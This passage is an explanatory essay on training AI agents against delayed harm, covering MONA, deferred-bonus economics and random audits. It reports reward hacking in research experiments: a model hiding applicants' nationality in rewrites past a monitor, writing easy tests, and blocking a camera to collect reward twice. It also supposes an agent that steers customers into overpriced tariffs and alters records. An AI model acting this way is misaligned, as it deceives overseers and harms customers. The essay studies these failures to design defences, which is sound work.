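If an agent learns to prepare tricks because they pay off later, a company can stop passing later rewards back to earlier actions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method of this kind, whose full name is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step *i* to maximise

*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …,

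the reward at that step plus the discounted rewards of all later steps. MONA maximises only

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ,

where *A*ᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. To make this estimate, the overseer may consult experts or even commission a research project. But the estimate must not depend on what the action actually led to.

Suppose the household agent moves a customer to paperless billing in March and to an overpriced tariff in April. Training the agent to minimise complaints over the year would reward this combination, because people who don't see their bills seldom complain about them. Under MONA, the reward for the March action depends only on how the overseer judges it in March, so training gives the agent no reason to use that action to prepare for the April tariff change.

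In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash judged invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey the nationality indirectly in its rewrites. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality detected almost nothing. After training with MONA instead, changing the nationality made no difference to the model's decisions.

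In another experiment, the model wrote test cases and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests. It scored higher than the MONA model in training but did worse on a separate set of good tests. In a simple grid world, an ordinary agent learned to block a camera with one box so that it could collect the delivery reward twice. The MONA agent delivered one box, as intended.

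Farquhar and colleagues then made approval depend on outcomes again, the case that matters most for hindsight auditing. They approved or disapproved of each rewritten loan application according to the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made from it. The hidden signals about nationality returned, because a summary with the right tone led to a decision that scored well. For future superhuman systems, Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer approval based on prediction to hindsight feedback, including the simulated kind used in RLHS.

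An agent trained with MONA misses good strategies that its overseer can't foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. AlphaGo would probably not have learned that move under MONA. With an efficient agent, this loss could be large. MONA also shares the main difficulty of prior approval, which is that plans are harder to judge than results. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

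MONA also doesn't prevent harm caused by a single action. An insurance contract that looks good to the overseer but contains a bad exclusion would still earn approval. The company could tell its overseers about past complaints so they judge later contracts better. But the more directly approval depends on results, the closer the method comes to ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Holding back the reward

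Employers faced the problem of delayed harm long before AI. A banker can earn a bonus today for a loan that defaults in three years. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2014), in *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay*, modelled an employee who must both win business, which the employer sees at once, and check it carefully, which shows only over time. They used the model to assess proposed rules that would delay bankers' bonuses or let employers take them back.

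An employer who waits before paying a bonus gets better evidence of what the employee did, but must offer more, because an employee who is impatient or needs the money now values a delayed bonus less. If each year's delay makes the bonus worth 10% less to her, an employer who postpones a £10,000 bonus for three years must offer about £13,700. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) derives the best timing from this trade-off. An earlier version, *Only time will tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2019), covers employees who also dislike risk. The best contract then pays them on more dates, and they have to perform better to earn the same amount later.

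Delaying reward looks easier with an AI agent than with a banker, because the company that trains the agent can choose its discount factor, γ, while the banker's employer has to accept her impatience. But deferred pay works because the banker will still be there in three years, will still want money, and knows today that she could lose it. A model receives its training reward only during training, so after its release the company has nothing to withhold. Threatening to retrain the model later works only if the model cares about its future training, and such a model has a reason to hide what it did. The longer an agent's reward depends on records it can alter, the more it also gains from altering them.

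Deferring payment may work better on the company that runs the agent than on the agent itself. If households could hold back part of the company's fee for two years, the company would lose money whenever a bad exclusion came to light. That would give it a reason to look for bad exclusions before households found them, but also a reason to make complaining difficult.

### Random audits

An overseer doesn't have to wait for complaints. The household company could pick contracts at random soon after the agent signs them and have inspectors read every clause. The inspectors could ask each household about medical devices and plans to move, and find out what rival suppliers would have charged. Let *q* be the share of contracts they audit, and *c* the chance that an audit finds a harm that is there. If they audit after 14 days, the penalty weighs

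*q* × *c* × γ¹⁴ × *F*.

With *c* = 0.9, and *F* = 20 and γ = 0.99 as before, auditing about 6.4% of contracts is enough to cancel a gain of 1, even if no customer ever complains. If the company can afford to audit only 1%, the penalty has to rise to about 128. The penalty is only a number in training, so it is easy to raise. At that audit rate, though, the agent would sign about 110 harmful contracts for each one that drew the penalty, so it would learn slowly and erratically.

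Audits can also show when complaints have stopped being a good measure of harm. In the earlier example, repairs cut complaints by 97% while the share of harmful contracts fell only from 8% to 4.1%. If inspectors audited 500 contracts before the repairs and 500 after, they would find about 36 harmful ones and then about 19, so the company would see that harmful contracts had fallen by only about half.

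Auditors have to sample from real use, because the harm may fall on only a few people. In Williams and colleagues' therapy experiment, 2% of users were vulnerable, and benchmarks with fixed questions missed the problem. A random sample of 150 conversations from that experiment would have a 95% chance of including at least one with a vulnerable user. If only one user in 10,000 were vulnerable, the same chance would require about 30,000 conversations. Auditors would then do better to concentrate on the people who seem most dependent on the AI or least likely to complain.

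Deep audits are expensive, so most checks will have to be shallower. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for the best mix of full and partial checks. Quick checks are a poor substitute for full ones, though, since evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study accepted between 48% and 70% of the trained models' wrong outputs. Training on the verdicts of auditors who regularly miss one kind of harm will favour that kind of harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

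The company can reduce this danger by using some audits only for measurement, not for training, preferably with different inspectors and methods. The agent must not be able to predict which contracts these inspectors will pick. But if the company keeps changing the agent until these audits look good, it is still selecting, though more slowly, for harms that these inspectors also miss.
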